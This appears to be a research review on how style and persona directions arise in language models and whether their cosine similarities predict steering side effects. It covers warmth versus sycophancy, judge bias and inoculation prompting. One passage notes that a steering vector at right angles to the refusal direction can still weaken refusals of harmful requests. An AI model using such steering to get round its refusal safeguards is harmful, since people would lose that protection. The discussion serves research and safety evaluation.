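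Directions that worked for steering appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method only works once the model can write coherent text in character. At the earliest usable checkpoint, the directions had a cosine of about 0.3 with their final versions. The cosine rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. Some of the rise may reflect a decrease in noise, because early checkpoints produced fewer answers that were good enough to use.

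The traits developed at different times. The evil direction reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous direction, the closest of the four to playful, barely worked even at the end of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, humour was easier to steer, although the model's output was rarely funny when it was prompted to be. Playful and poetic directions may also form at different times, in which case they can't overlap until both have formed.

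These results show that a model can form trait directions from ordinary text alone, which the training-text explanation requires. They provide less evidence about overlap between traits. The best evidence is a two-dimensional map of all the directions, on which those for evil and impolite move in parallel as training proceeds. Malicious characters in fiction are often rude, so this is consistent with the model learning traits together when they occur together. But the prompts for both traits also describe unpleasant people, which could explain the similarity, and a two-dimensional map of directions with thousands of dimensions can be misleading.

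### Warm answers that don't flatter

Warmth and sycophancy offer a more direct test, because a text can be warm without being sycophantic. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) had language models answer 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, from very cold to very warm. The facts, the recommendation and the degree of agreement with the user had to stay the same at every level. For 503 of the prompts, a good answer had to contradict the user. A model that reviewed the answers without knowing their intended warmth found no answer at any level that endorsed the user's mistaken belief.

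Ogasawara and colleagues computed a warmth direction in Llama 2 7B Chat from the very warm and very cold answers, and a sycophancy direction from an existing set of multiple-choice questions. They then plotted the activations for both sets of texts along the two directions. The region for warm but not sycophantic text was almost empty, and it stayed almost empty after they changed the coordinates so that moving along one direction no longer counted as moving along the other.

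There were many warm, honest answers, but their activations weren't where one would expect. One possible reason is that kind people in the training text mostly agree with whoever they are being kind to, and the model learned the two habits together. Another is that the sycophantic answers in the existing questions are also warmer, so the "sycophancy" direction partly measures warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues favour something like the second reason, since they suspect some texts designed to have one trait have both.

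The two sets of texts also differ in subject and format, which could shift their positions on the plot. This is a serious possibility because the average sycophantic answer was close to the average cold answer after the change of coordinates. We would expect the opposite if the model treated warmth and sycophancy as nearly the same thing. The empty region therefore suggests that the model inherited a link between the traits from human writing, but doesn't prove it. To prove it, someone would also have to count how often warm disagreement occurs in the training text.

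The same kind of test could be applied to the running example of poetic and playful writing, using texts that have only one of the two styles, such as a plain haiku about rain or a silly pun about tax returns. If a model's activations for many such texts still fell in the region for texts with both styles, the styles would be more closely linked in the model than in the texts.

### More features than dimensions

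A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. One possible explanation for the overlap is that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap, and that the directions for styles are among them.

Superposition is the name for representing more features than there are dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain it with two features stored in a single number. Suppose that the features are "this text is a recipe" and "this text is a contract", each either 0 or 1, and that the model stores

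$$h=f_1-f_2 .$$

A value of 1 means the text is a recipe, −1 means it is a contract, and 0 means it is neither. The code fails only when a text is both, because the two features cancel and give 0. If each feature occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the other, one text in 10,000 is both. Reading the code correctly requires a nonlinear step that treats positive and negative values separately. The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance.

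Three features can fit into two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only one feature is active, the model can recover it exactly, because the other two readings are negative and a nonlinear step can set them to zero. But if all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero. Researchers call this unwanted mixing "interference".

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Features that tended to occur together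 got directions at right angles if there was room, and neighbouring directions otherwise.

Most of these toy features were unrelated, so overlap was just a drawback of storing more of them. Words in real text are often related. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. When the network had only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters, and their overlap was useful. For example, the word "December" in a passage helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

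Putting two styles on the same axis is worthwhile only if they are correlated. Suppose a model has one number to store how playful and how poetic a text is, and the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of $r$. Storing their sum preserves $(1+r)/2$ of the total variance, while storing only playfulness and estimating the poetic score from it preserves $(1+r^2)/2$. If $r$ is 0, both methods preserve 50%. If $r$ is 0.8, the sum preserves 90% and playfulness alone preserves 82%.

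A shortage of dimensions therefore increases the overlap that the training text causes. In the experiment by Prieto and colleagues, the clusters weakened when the network had 800 dimensions. They returned when training penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does, because grouping correlated words needs smaller weights than storing each word separately. So related styles might overlap even in a model with plenty of dimensions.

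Without correlation, limited dimensions can't explain much. A result called the Welch bound says how much overlap a shortage of room forces. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest cosine, ignoring sign, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}} .$$

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine between any two must be at least 0.0156. Adding more features barely raises this minimum, which never exceeds $1/\sqrt{m}$, the typical cosine between random directions in $m$ dimensions. Researchers have found cosines of 0.46 between casual and empathetic tones and 0.68 between extraversion and openness, about thirty and forty times the minimum.

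The other premises are also less secure than they look. Nobody knows how many features a language model represents, so the claim that they outnumber the dimensions is plausible but untested. Even if some directions must overlap, the directions for styles might not be among them. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that two features that never occur together don't interfere, whatever the angle between them. A model could therefore give sonnets and tax forms similar directions with almost no interference. Playful and poetic writing do occur together, so overlap between their directions would cause errors unless it were useful.

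One way to tell whether features overlap because they are related or because of accidental crowding is to train several models and compare them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes an experiment with ten toy models in each setting, which differed only in their random starting points. The researchers compared the models' cosines between the same pairs of classes. When the inputs were uncorrelated, different classes overlapped in different models, and the correlation between their sets of cosines was only about 0.17. When all the inputs were correlated, that figure rose to between 0.80 and 0.92. If the directions for playful and poetic were similar in all language models trained from different starting points, accidental crowding would be a poor explanation.

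### Post-training sets one default register

A chat model answers most questions in the same plain register, and researchers often measure a style by its difference from these plain answers. If post-training shifted the plain answers away from all other text, every style direction would share a component that reverses that shift.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose that the playful, poetic and skeptical directions have length 1 and are at right angles before post-training. Post-training then moves the plain answers a distance $s$, at right angles to all three directions, and leaves the styled answers where they were. Each style direction gains the same extra piece, and the cosine between any two becomes

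$$\frac{s^2}{1+s^2} .$$

A shift of 1.33 raises the cosine from 0 to 0.64, even though the model's representation of the three styles hasn't changed.

The distance between plain and styled answers may predate post-training, although the argument assumes that post-training creates it. Pretraining text includes plenty of plain writing, such as encyclopedias and instruction manuals, so a pretrained model may already represent plain explanation as unlike jokes and verse. Post-training would then only select an existing register. The Assistant Axis doesn't settle this, since a measurement on a finished chat model can't show when the assistant became so different from the other characters.

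Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide the best comparison of a model before and after post-training. They took directions from the pretrained OLMo-3 and used them to steer the model after each of three later stages. Even directions from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced them. But the stages changed how strongly the model responded:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, weakened only the impolite direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because the examples are polite.
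- Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, weakened the evil and sycophantic directions.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made little further difference.

Training on polite answers made a rude style harder to induce, which fits the idea of a default register. This result concerns the strength of steering and doesn't show whether the angles between traits changed. A direct test would run the same playful, poetic, skeptical and plain texts through a model before and after post-training. If each version wrote its own texts, a change in the cosines could come from the writing.

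The other assumption is that researchers measure every style from the assistant's default, but they can choose a different baseline. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026), which aims to imitate individual human tutors, describes training a model on tutoring conversations and having it write what an average tutor would say next. The method then learns the change from that reply to a particular tutor's. Such a baseline should remove what the tutors have in common, whatever the cause, so if the overlap fell after a change of baseline, that wouldn't by itself point to post-training as the cause.

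### The texts vary more than one style

The overlap could also come from the texts used to measure it, even if the model represents the styles separately. This would happen if texts meant to vary one style also varied others, and if these unintended differences were similar from style to style and large enough to affect the measurement.

Tran and colleagues tested how well a model can change one aspect of style at a time. They took 200 rewrites for each of six aspects and had GPT-4.1 score the change in every aspect on a scale from 0 to 5.

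| Aspect the rewrite was meant to change | It changed most | It was among the two that changed most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 98.5% | 100% |
| Tone | 93.5% | 96.5% |
| Syntax | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| Perspective | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| Figurative language | 50.5% | 59.0% |
| Structure | 25.5% | 51.0% |

The result for figurative language matters most for the running example, since poetic writing relies on it. In 41% of the rewrites meant to change figurative language, it was not among the two aspects that changed most. A "poetic" direction derived from similar rewrites could therefore contain a good deal of tone and syntax. The high scores don't rule out this mixing either, because a rewrite that scored 4 for vocabulary and 3 for tone would count as a success.

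The least successful rewrites, those for figurative language and structure, produced the least overlap. Their directions lay mostly outside the component that all the aspects share, while the directions for vocabulary and tone lay almost entirely along it. Accidental changes to other aspects are therefore a poor explanation for the shared component, because they would have produced the most overlap in the least successful rewrites, which change several aspects at once.

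A better candidate is the writing style of the model that wrote the rewrites. Suppose this style adds a fixed vector $m$ to the representation of every rewrite. Each direction is the original minus the rewrite, so every direction contains $-m$. This vector makes up most of the direction when the intended change is small, as when the model only swaps some words, and less of it when the model rearranges the whole text. This would produce the pattern that Tran and colleagues found.

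The idea is easy to check with the existing vectors. If the shared part is the same vector in every direction, it must have the same length in each. Given the share of each direction it takes up, the structure direction should then be about 1.7 times as long as the vocabulary direction. Another test would be to have people or a different model write the rewrites. The model's manner probably doesn't explain all of the overlap, because the direction from a single neutral rewrite steered so poorly.

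Even careful instructions don't remove every unintended difference. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to control length in the warmth texts, but the very warm answer was still longer than the very cold one for 79.5% of the prompts, and was 7.7 words longer on average across all prompts. A classifier given only simple counts, such as those of words, punctuation and pronouns, sorted the answers into cold, neutral and warm with 66% accuracy, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common group.

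These unintended differences create overlap only if they are similar across styles, as extra length often is. Exclamation marks in playful answers and line breaks in poetic ones would probably not make the playful and poetic directions more similar. Steering along these directions usually produces the intended style, so they must also capture more than the unintended differences.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

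Five experiments could distinguish between the explanations. The table shows how each experiment should affect the overlap between playful and poetic if only one explanation were true.

| Experiment | Training text | Limited dimensions | Post-training | Measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the same texts through a model before and after post-training | Similar in both | Similar in both | Much larger afterwards | Similar in both |
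| Use new writers, and separate plain answers for each style | Stays | Stays | Stays | Falls |
| Retrain the model from several random starts | The same pairs overlap | Different pairs overlap | The same pairs overlap | The same pairs overlap |
| Train a wider model on the same text | May fall | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Change the training text so that the two styles occur independently | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays |

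For the last experiment, it would be better to remove only enough texts that are both playful and poetic to make the combination as common as chance would predict. If every such text were deleted, the overlap might survive for a new reason, because styles that never occur together can share a direction without interfering with each other. Classifying the styles across a whole training set would take a lot of compute, so a small model is the natural place to start.

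The first two experiments require no training and could use the published versions of OLMo-3. Researchers could also use its saved checkpoints to track the cosine between playful and poetic through pretraining. If the overlap appears before post-training and remains with new writers and separate plain answers, the training text becomes the most likely cause. If the overlap nearly disappears with new texts, the measurement produced most of it, and the other three explanations can account for little.

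## Whether overlapping directions predict overlapping behaviour

In experiments, steering a model toward one style is more likely to bring in some of another if the two styles' directions have a high cosine similarity. Researchers have used cosine similarity to guess these side effects, but it is a poor predictor of their size. It also can't show when an effect is one-way, as when steering toward playfulness makes answers more poetic but steering toward poetry doesn't make them more playful.

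The inference rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. Suppose that an answer becomes more poetic when the activations move along some readout direction $r_{\text{poetic}}$, and that movement at right angles to it makes no difference. Steering toward playful with strength $\alpha$ then changes how poetic the answer is by

$$\alpha\; v_{\text{playful}}\cdot r_{\text{poetic}} .$$

This is proportional to the cosine between the two styles only if $r_{\text{poetic}}$ points the same way as the poetic style direction, and it may not. The rows below use the made-up directions $v_i=0.8\,c+0.6\,p_i$ from earlier, where $c$ is the shared axis and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are specific to playful and poetic. In every row, the cosine between the two directions is 0.64 and $\alpha$ is 1.

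| Readout for playful | Readout for poetic | Change in poetic from playful steering | Change in playful from poetic steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $v_1$ | $v_2$ | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $p_1-0.5\,c$ | $c$ | 0.8 | −0.4 |

In the last row, any departure from the plain register makes a text more poetic, but a text is playful only if it jokes without departing too far. Steering toward either style strengthens that style, by 0.2 for playful and 0.8 for poetic. Playful steering also makes the text more poetic, whereas poetic steering makes it less playful.

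### Asking for one style and getting another

Cross-effects can also run in opposite directions when people ask for a style in the prompt. Cho and colleagues took 12 styles that researchers often request in papers on conversational agents: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient. They gave three models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini) 200 opening messages, half from chatbot logs and half from everyday dialogues. Each model answered five times per style, with an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response", and once without a style instruction.

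The judge compared each styled answer with the neutral one on all 12 styles, not just the style the prompt had requested, and had to pick a winner each time. This produced a table of 144 win rates, where 50% means no effect.

Concise answers won only 25.6% of the comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Asking for efficiency shortened answers about as often, but those answers won 33.8% of the comparisons on helpfulness, so how often answers got shorter doesn't fully explain the loss. Three pairs of styles had opposite effects.

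| Styles A and B | Asked for A, win rate on B | Asked for B, win rate on A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert and efficient | 66.0% | 34.6% or 37.8% |
| Impartial and concise | 57.7% | 44.9% |
| Empathetic and impartial | 57.6% | 40.1% |

(The paper gives both figures for efficient answers judged on expertise.)

Some of this asymmetry may come from ambiguity in the style words rather than from the models. Models asked to be efficient mostly write less, but the judge seems to reward density of information when it assesses efficiency, since expert answers won 66.0% of comparisons on efficiency but only 42.5% on conciseness. Similarly, models asked to be playful might write jokes, while a judge might also count whimsical description as playful, including the kind found in poems.

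The effects were also generally stronger in everyday conversation than in tasks, where GPT-5-mini showed only weak effects. Asking for a playful answer may therefore have different side effects in a chat about the weather than in a reply about a software error.

Cho and colleagues did not compare these win rates with the angles between style directions, so their results don't test the inference directly. They do show that cross-effects needn't be mutual. (Their attempts to repair the side effects sometimes weakened the style they had asked for.)

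### Steering toward one behaviour and scoring 67

Ong and colleagues ran the fullest test of whether geometry predicts behaviour. They listed 67 behaviours of chat assistants, from writing unit tests to showing empathy, and studied them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours closest to playful, poetic and skeptical writing, though not exact matches, are inserting humour, using analogies, disclosing uncertainty and narrative expansion (adding sensory detail and atmosphere to a story).

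They built what they call a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each behaviour they steered toward and a column for each behaviour they scored:

1. For each behaviour, they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing it and one suppressing it, and computed a difference of means at the last token of the prompt.
2. They found the widest range of steering strengths, from negative to positive, over which the text did not degenerate.
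3. They steered at five strengths in that range on 96 prompts, including coding requests, complaints and creative writing, and generated four answers at each strength.
4. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, almost all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the steering strength increased.

If $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of that line for prompt $p$ when steering toward behaviour $i$ and scoring behaviour $j$, the cross-effect is

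$$\Delta_{ij}=w_i\,\frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\hat\beta_{ijp} ,$$

where $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths. It estimates how much the score for $j$ changes between steering fully away from $i$ and steering fully toward it. The whole procedure took about 128,000 answers per model. Not every direction worked, so only 47 to 52 of the behaviours have a usable row in each model, but all 67 could be scored.

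Steering significantly changed another behaviour in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, so a typical direction had 22 to 33 side effects. Some were large. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward using analogies raised the score for explaining things simply to a beginner by 0.89 points. The pattern was fairly repeatable, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 between matrices built from separate halves of the prompts.

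A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. It ranges from punchy, minimal answers to elaborate answers with unprompted suggestions, examples and step-by-step explanations. The playful and poetic styles could therefore have similar side effects without either inducing the other. For example, if both make answers more elaborate, both will tend to add examples.

Length is part of this pattern but doesn't seem to explain most of it. The more strongly a direction pushed answers toward elaboration, the more it tended to lengthen them, with a correlation of 0.93 or 0.94. But a prediction from length alone, which assumes that steered answers change as ordinary answers do when they get longer, explained at most 19% of the variance in the cross-effects. Removing the judge's usual response to length from the scores also left the pattern as strong as before. So steering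 along these directions seems to change how the extra words are used, as well as how many there are.

Elaboration does not explain every cross-effect. In 43% to 50% of the significant ones, most of the effect remained after the researchers removed the elaboration pattern. For example, a playful direction could make answers more elaborate and also separately change how poetic they are.

### Why cosine similarity can't predict both effects

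On Gemma-3-4B, thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness, possibly because a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer that begins by admitting ignorance may stop there. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). Nearly all of these pairs held up when Ong and colleagues retested them.

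A symmetric measure can't get both signs right in such a pair, because it makes the same prediction for $\Delta_{ij}$ and $\Delta_{ji}$. Neither whitening nor removing a shared component helps, because the result is still a cosine between two directions, which is symmetric.

Opposite signs put a limit on how well a cosine could do, but the limit is generous. A symmetric measure has to miss only one effect in each opposite-signed pair, so it could still get the sign right for 87% to 91% of the effects in mutually coupled pairs. For the sizes of the effects, we can split the square part of the matrix into two pieces,

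$$\Delta_{ij}=\tfrac12(\Delta_{ij}+\Delta_{ji})+\tfrac12(\Delta_{ij}-\Delta_{ji}) ,$$

and no symmetric measure can account for the second piece. It holds 35% to 41% of the total squared size in the three models, some of which is noise. That leaves at most 59% to 65% for a perfect symmetric measure.

Actual cosines did much worse than that. The best version explained 23% of the variance, on Gemma-3-12B, where the plain cosine explained 1%. Asymmetry is therefore only part of the problem, and even the average of the two effects in a pair depends on more than the angle between the directions. Whitening helps on some models but not on others, so a researcher would have to measure the cross-effects to find out which cosine predicts them.

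Even these modest successes may depend on steering every behaviour at the same layer. In a smaller experiment on Gemma-3-4B, each of 26 behaviours was steered at its own layer, and the cosines explained none of the variance. The two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the number of prompts, so the layers may not be the only reason the results differed.

Cosines were particularly poor at predicting how a steering vector affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation in any of the three models between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. A playful direction at right angles to refusal could still make a model more willing to help with something dangerous, even though developers sometimes treat a low cosine as a sign that a new vector won't interfere with refusals.

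### Predicting side effects from unsteered text

An asymmetric forecast needs one kind of direction for the behaviour that is steered and another for the behaviour that changes. Ong and colleagues obtained both without measuring the side effects they wanted to predict. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers from each model, recorded the activations at the steering layer and four or five layers later, and had the judge score the answers.

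From these they learned a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the activation at the later layer. They also learned a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast carries the steering direction forward through the model and then applies the probe:

$$\hat M_{ij}=(W v_i)\cdot r_j .$$

Swapping the two behaviours gives $(Wv_j)\cdot r_i$, which can have a different size or the opposite sign. The made-up example works the same way but omits $W$.

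*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) provides separate evidence that detecting and producing a trait can require different directions. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find directions that predict the characters' scores. The directions from the last token of the prompt cleanly separated adjectives at opposite ends of each trait, but steering with them did not reliably change which statements about itself the model chose.

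For each model, Ong and colleagues took the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects and checked whether the predicted signs were correct.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance in cross-effects explained by the plain cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| The same, for the best version of the cosine | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| Correct signs in the top tenth, propagation forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
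| Correct signs in the top tenth, plain cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |

The propagation forecast did clearly better than always guessing the more common sign, which was right 50% to 58% of the time. But the last row, from an appendix, weakens the case against cosines. When the researchers used the plain cosine to select the top tenth instead, it was nearly as accurate as the propagation forecast, and the difference was not statistically significant in any model. So a cosine that is large for a given model carries information about the sign.

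The case for propagation is stronger for ranking all the side effects of a new direction. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. It also covers behaviours for which nobody has found a working steering vector. But the measurements are repeatable enough to allow correlations of 0.83 or more, so the forecast still misses most of what determines the side effects.

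How much a behaviour changes depends much more on the behaviour itself than on what the model is steered toward. The behaviour being scored explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of the effects, while the one being steered explained 5% to 15%. If almost any steering disturbs poetry, for example, playful steering would change it whatever the cosine between the two. Two styles could also affect each other by very different amounts, even though the cosine is the same in both directions, if one is easily disturbed and the other isn't.

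### A high cosine with a small side effect

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the persona-vector recipe to compute vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait. They describe the ten vectors as approximately orthogonal, but some pairs are far from orthogonal. Calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.75, outgoing and careless 0.64, and nervous and careless 0.60. They tested what the overlap between nervous and careless, which is close to the 0.64 in the made-up example, meant for behaviour.

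| Strength of nervous steering | Nervousness, out of 100 | Carelessness, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At the highest strength, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. The side effect had the sign expected from the cosine but was only 18% as large as the main effect. This ratio varied with strength and was 24% at a strength of 1.

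The cosine poorly predicts how much nervous steering raises carelessness. If the nervous and careless vectors are equally long, nervous steering at a strength of 2 moves the activations 1.2 units along the careless vector. Steering 1 unit along the careless vector raised carelessness by 81 points. If carelessness depended only on the position along that vector, nervous steering should have raised it by more than 81 points, but the increase was only 15. Unless the nervous vector is several times shorter, the part of it perpendicular to the careless vector must have reduced carelessness, or carelessness must depend on something else.

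The cosine still had some predictive value. Feng and colleagues also steered toward inventiveness, whose vector has little similarity to the carelessness vector. At a strength of 1, this raised carelessness by 0.7 points, compared with 7.7 for steering toward nervousness. Adding the inventiveness and nervousness vectors together raised it by 8.4 points, exactly the sum of their separate effects. If side effects usually add up like this, steering toward playful and skeptical at once could make a text noticeably more poetic even if neither did so on its own. But this is one combination at one strength, and the researchers never steered toward carelessness to measure the effect on nervousness.

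The effect of steering also depends on the setting. Frising and Balcells could change which self-descriptions Llama chose from a list by steering it toward or away from extraversion. When the prompt described an extroverted character, steering had no effect. Steering also had little visible effect on open-ended answers, although they judged those only by reading them. The steering vector and its cosines with other vectors were the same in every case, so a cosine can't predict when a prompt will override the steering.

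### When the judge mixes up the styles

All of these cross-effects are scores from language models, and a judge that confuses two styles can report a side effect that isn't there. Suppose that a judge's score for one style includes a fraction $k$ of whatever change it sees in the other. Then

$$\text{measured side effect}=\text{real side effect}+k\times\text{main effect} .$$

For nervous and careless, a $k$ of 0.18 would account for all 15.4 points with no real change in carelessness. Feng and colleagues compared their judge with three human experts and found an average correlation of 0.91. However, the comparison seems to have covered only how well each answer showed the trait that the vector was meant to produce. To test this possibility, the experts would also have had to rate how careless the nervous answers were.

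Psychologists call this kind of spillover a halo effect. In an extreme case, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had model judges score answers separately on style, correctness and other criteria, and found that the style score correlated perfectly with the overall score. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a model judge's scores for separate qualities of an essay had an average correlation of 0.26 across 12 judges, after allowing for real differences between the essays. On two sets of essays that people had also scored, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible human rater, so replacing the model with one person would not solve the problem.

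Agreement between judges also offers little reassurance. Ong and colleagues had a second model rescore some of their answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. But judges can agree because they respond to the same superficial features, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. On five public datasets, a model given only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine model judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

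Human checks of the cross-effect matrix were limited. One of the researchers rated 20 test answers for each of 15 behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The judge's rankings met the agreed standard, a correlation of at least 0.70, for only four of the behaviours, including using analogies (0.81).

Ong and colleagues have good evidence that their judge doesn't simply give similar scores for everything. On unsteered answers, the largest shared pattern in the scores for the 67 behaviours accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance, compared with about 64% of the variance in the cross-effects. A general tendency to score behaviours alike should have shown up in both. The judge could still confuse two particular behaviours, and playful and poetic are a likely pair.

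The opposite-signed effects are harder to explain by confusion. A judge that mistakes some playfulness for poetry, and some poetry for playfulness, would make both effects look more positive, which would tend to hide opposite signs rather than create them. Cho and colleagues' result for empathy is more doubtful. Empathetic answers won 57.6% of comparisons on impartiality, almost the same as the 57.7% reported for answers meant to be impartial. Cho and colleagues also report 57.7% for impartial answers judged on conciseness, so one of the two 57.7% figures may be an error. They suggest that the judge mistook attentive listening for fairness.

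The remedy is to measure the confusion directly. People could write plain haiku, silly puns and dry objections about the same subjects, and others could confirm that each text has only one of the three styles. If the judge gives the puns higher poetic scores than plain answers, the difference is an estimate of how much it confuses the two styles. Cross-effects much larger than this confusion would produce are likely to be real. The check should also include texts with a faint second style, because a judge can miss real side effects. The emotion classifier, for example, failed to detect most of the sadness that human readers noticed.

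### What a cosine between playful and poetic would license

Suppose a researcher measures playful and poetic directions against plain answers in a chat model and finds a cosine of 0.64 between them. If that is among the largest cosines in the model, it is reasonable to predict that steering toward playfulness will make answers more poetic rather than less. Judging by the three models in the table, this prediction would be right about two-thirds or three-quarters of the time. Those rates come mostly from behaviours such as giving examples and explaining policies, so they are only a rough guide for literary styles.

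The researcher could not infer that the side effect will be 64% as large as the main effect, or even that it will be noticeable. The prediction about playful steering also doesn't establish what poetic steering will do. If poetic steering fills the text with solemn imagery, it could easily leave less room for jokes. The cosine also doesn't show what will happen when a user's prompt asks for a playful answer, because the prompt may change the activations in ways that adding the playful direction does not.

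A cosine near zero between two styles' directions would not guarantee that the styles are independent. In the smaller experiment with separate steering layers, Ong and colleagues found significant side effects at every level of similarity. Steering toward either playful or skeptical might add rhetorical questions, for example, so the two styles could affect each other even if their directions were at right angles.

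Playful, poetic and skeptical have three cosines, one for each pair, but six cross-effects, one in each direction for each pair, so all six cross-effects have to be measured. Public cross-effect matrices already show how humour, analogies and uncertainty affect one another in three small models. Doing the same for playful, poetic and skeptical requires steering toward each style at several strengths on the same questions. Human readers and model judges would then rate every answer for all three styles, including the ones it wasn't steered toward.

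## What happens when a model is trained on two styles at once

Suppose a developer wants a model to write poetically, but all the poetic training answers are also skeptical. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach both styles. Researchers call learning only one of them selective learning, and it ought to be harder when the styles overlap in the model. In an experiment on this pair, an instruction meant to block skepticism also blocked the poetic style. The model seems to have tied both styles to the exact wording of the instruction, so overlap is probably not the main reason the poetic style was blocked.

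### Asking for the unwanted style

Inoculation prompting adds to every training request an instruction to use the unwanted style, but leaves the training answers unchanged. The developer drops the instruction after training. If the method works, the model is poetic all the time but skeptical only when asked to be.

Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues ran the experiment described earlier, in which a request for Spanish kept a model from learning Spanish but not capital letters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems and tested it on everyday requests. When they requested capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The separation wasn't perfect, because asking for Spanish also made the model use capitals less, but this didn't happen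 when they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, which leaves training with less to correct. A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the model would choose Spanish with probability $q$, and let $z$ be the log-odds of that choice. The loss on a Spanish answer is $-\log q$, and training raises $z$ in proportion to

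$$\frac{\partial \log q}{\partial z}=1-q .$$

The instruction might raise $q$ from 0.01 to 0.95, which would reduce the push from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn them.

A second experiment supports this account. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob." and in capital letters when it was "You are Alice." They then used these two sentences as inoculation prompts. The Bob prompt blocked Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, although it doesn't mention a language. The Alice prompt was less effective against capitals.

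In the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction induces a behaviour before training, the better it tends to block that behaviour. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. Instructions unrelated to the behaviour did much worse.

Inoculation can also block traits it wasn't meant to block. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) cite a result from Wichers and colleagues in which inoculating against playfulness also kept a model from learning empathy. This may be because the two styles overlap, since playful and empathetic answers are both warm.

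### Poetic answers that are also skeptical

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tried the method on two pairs of traits that include all three styles of the running example. They prompted a model to answer about 10,000 requests from the public collection instruction_wild, with both traits of a pair in each answer. One set of answers was poetic and skeptical, and the other was French and playful. The aim was to keep the poetic style from the first set and the French from the second. They then fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on each set, with different text in front of the requests.

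| Text in front of each training request | Trait to keep (poetic or French) | Style to block (skeptical or playful) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A neutral phrase, "Give a response to the following message:" | Learned | Learned |
| One fixed request for the unwanted style | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| Thousands of rephrasings of that request | Mostly restored | Slightly higher than with the fixed request |
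| An irrelevant statement, such as a fact about bismuth | Suppressed in some cases | Suppressed in some cases |

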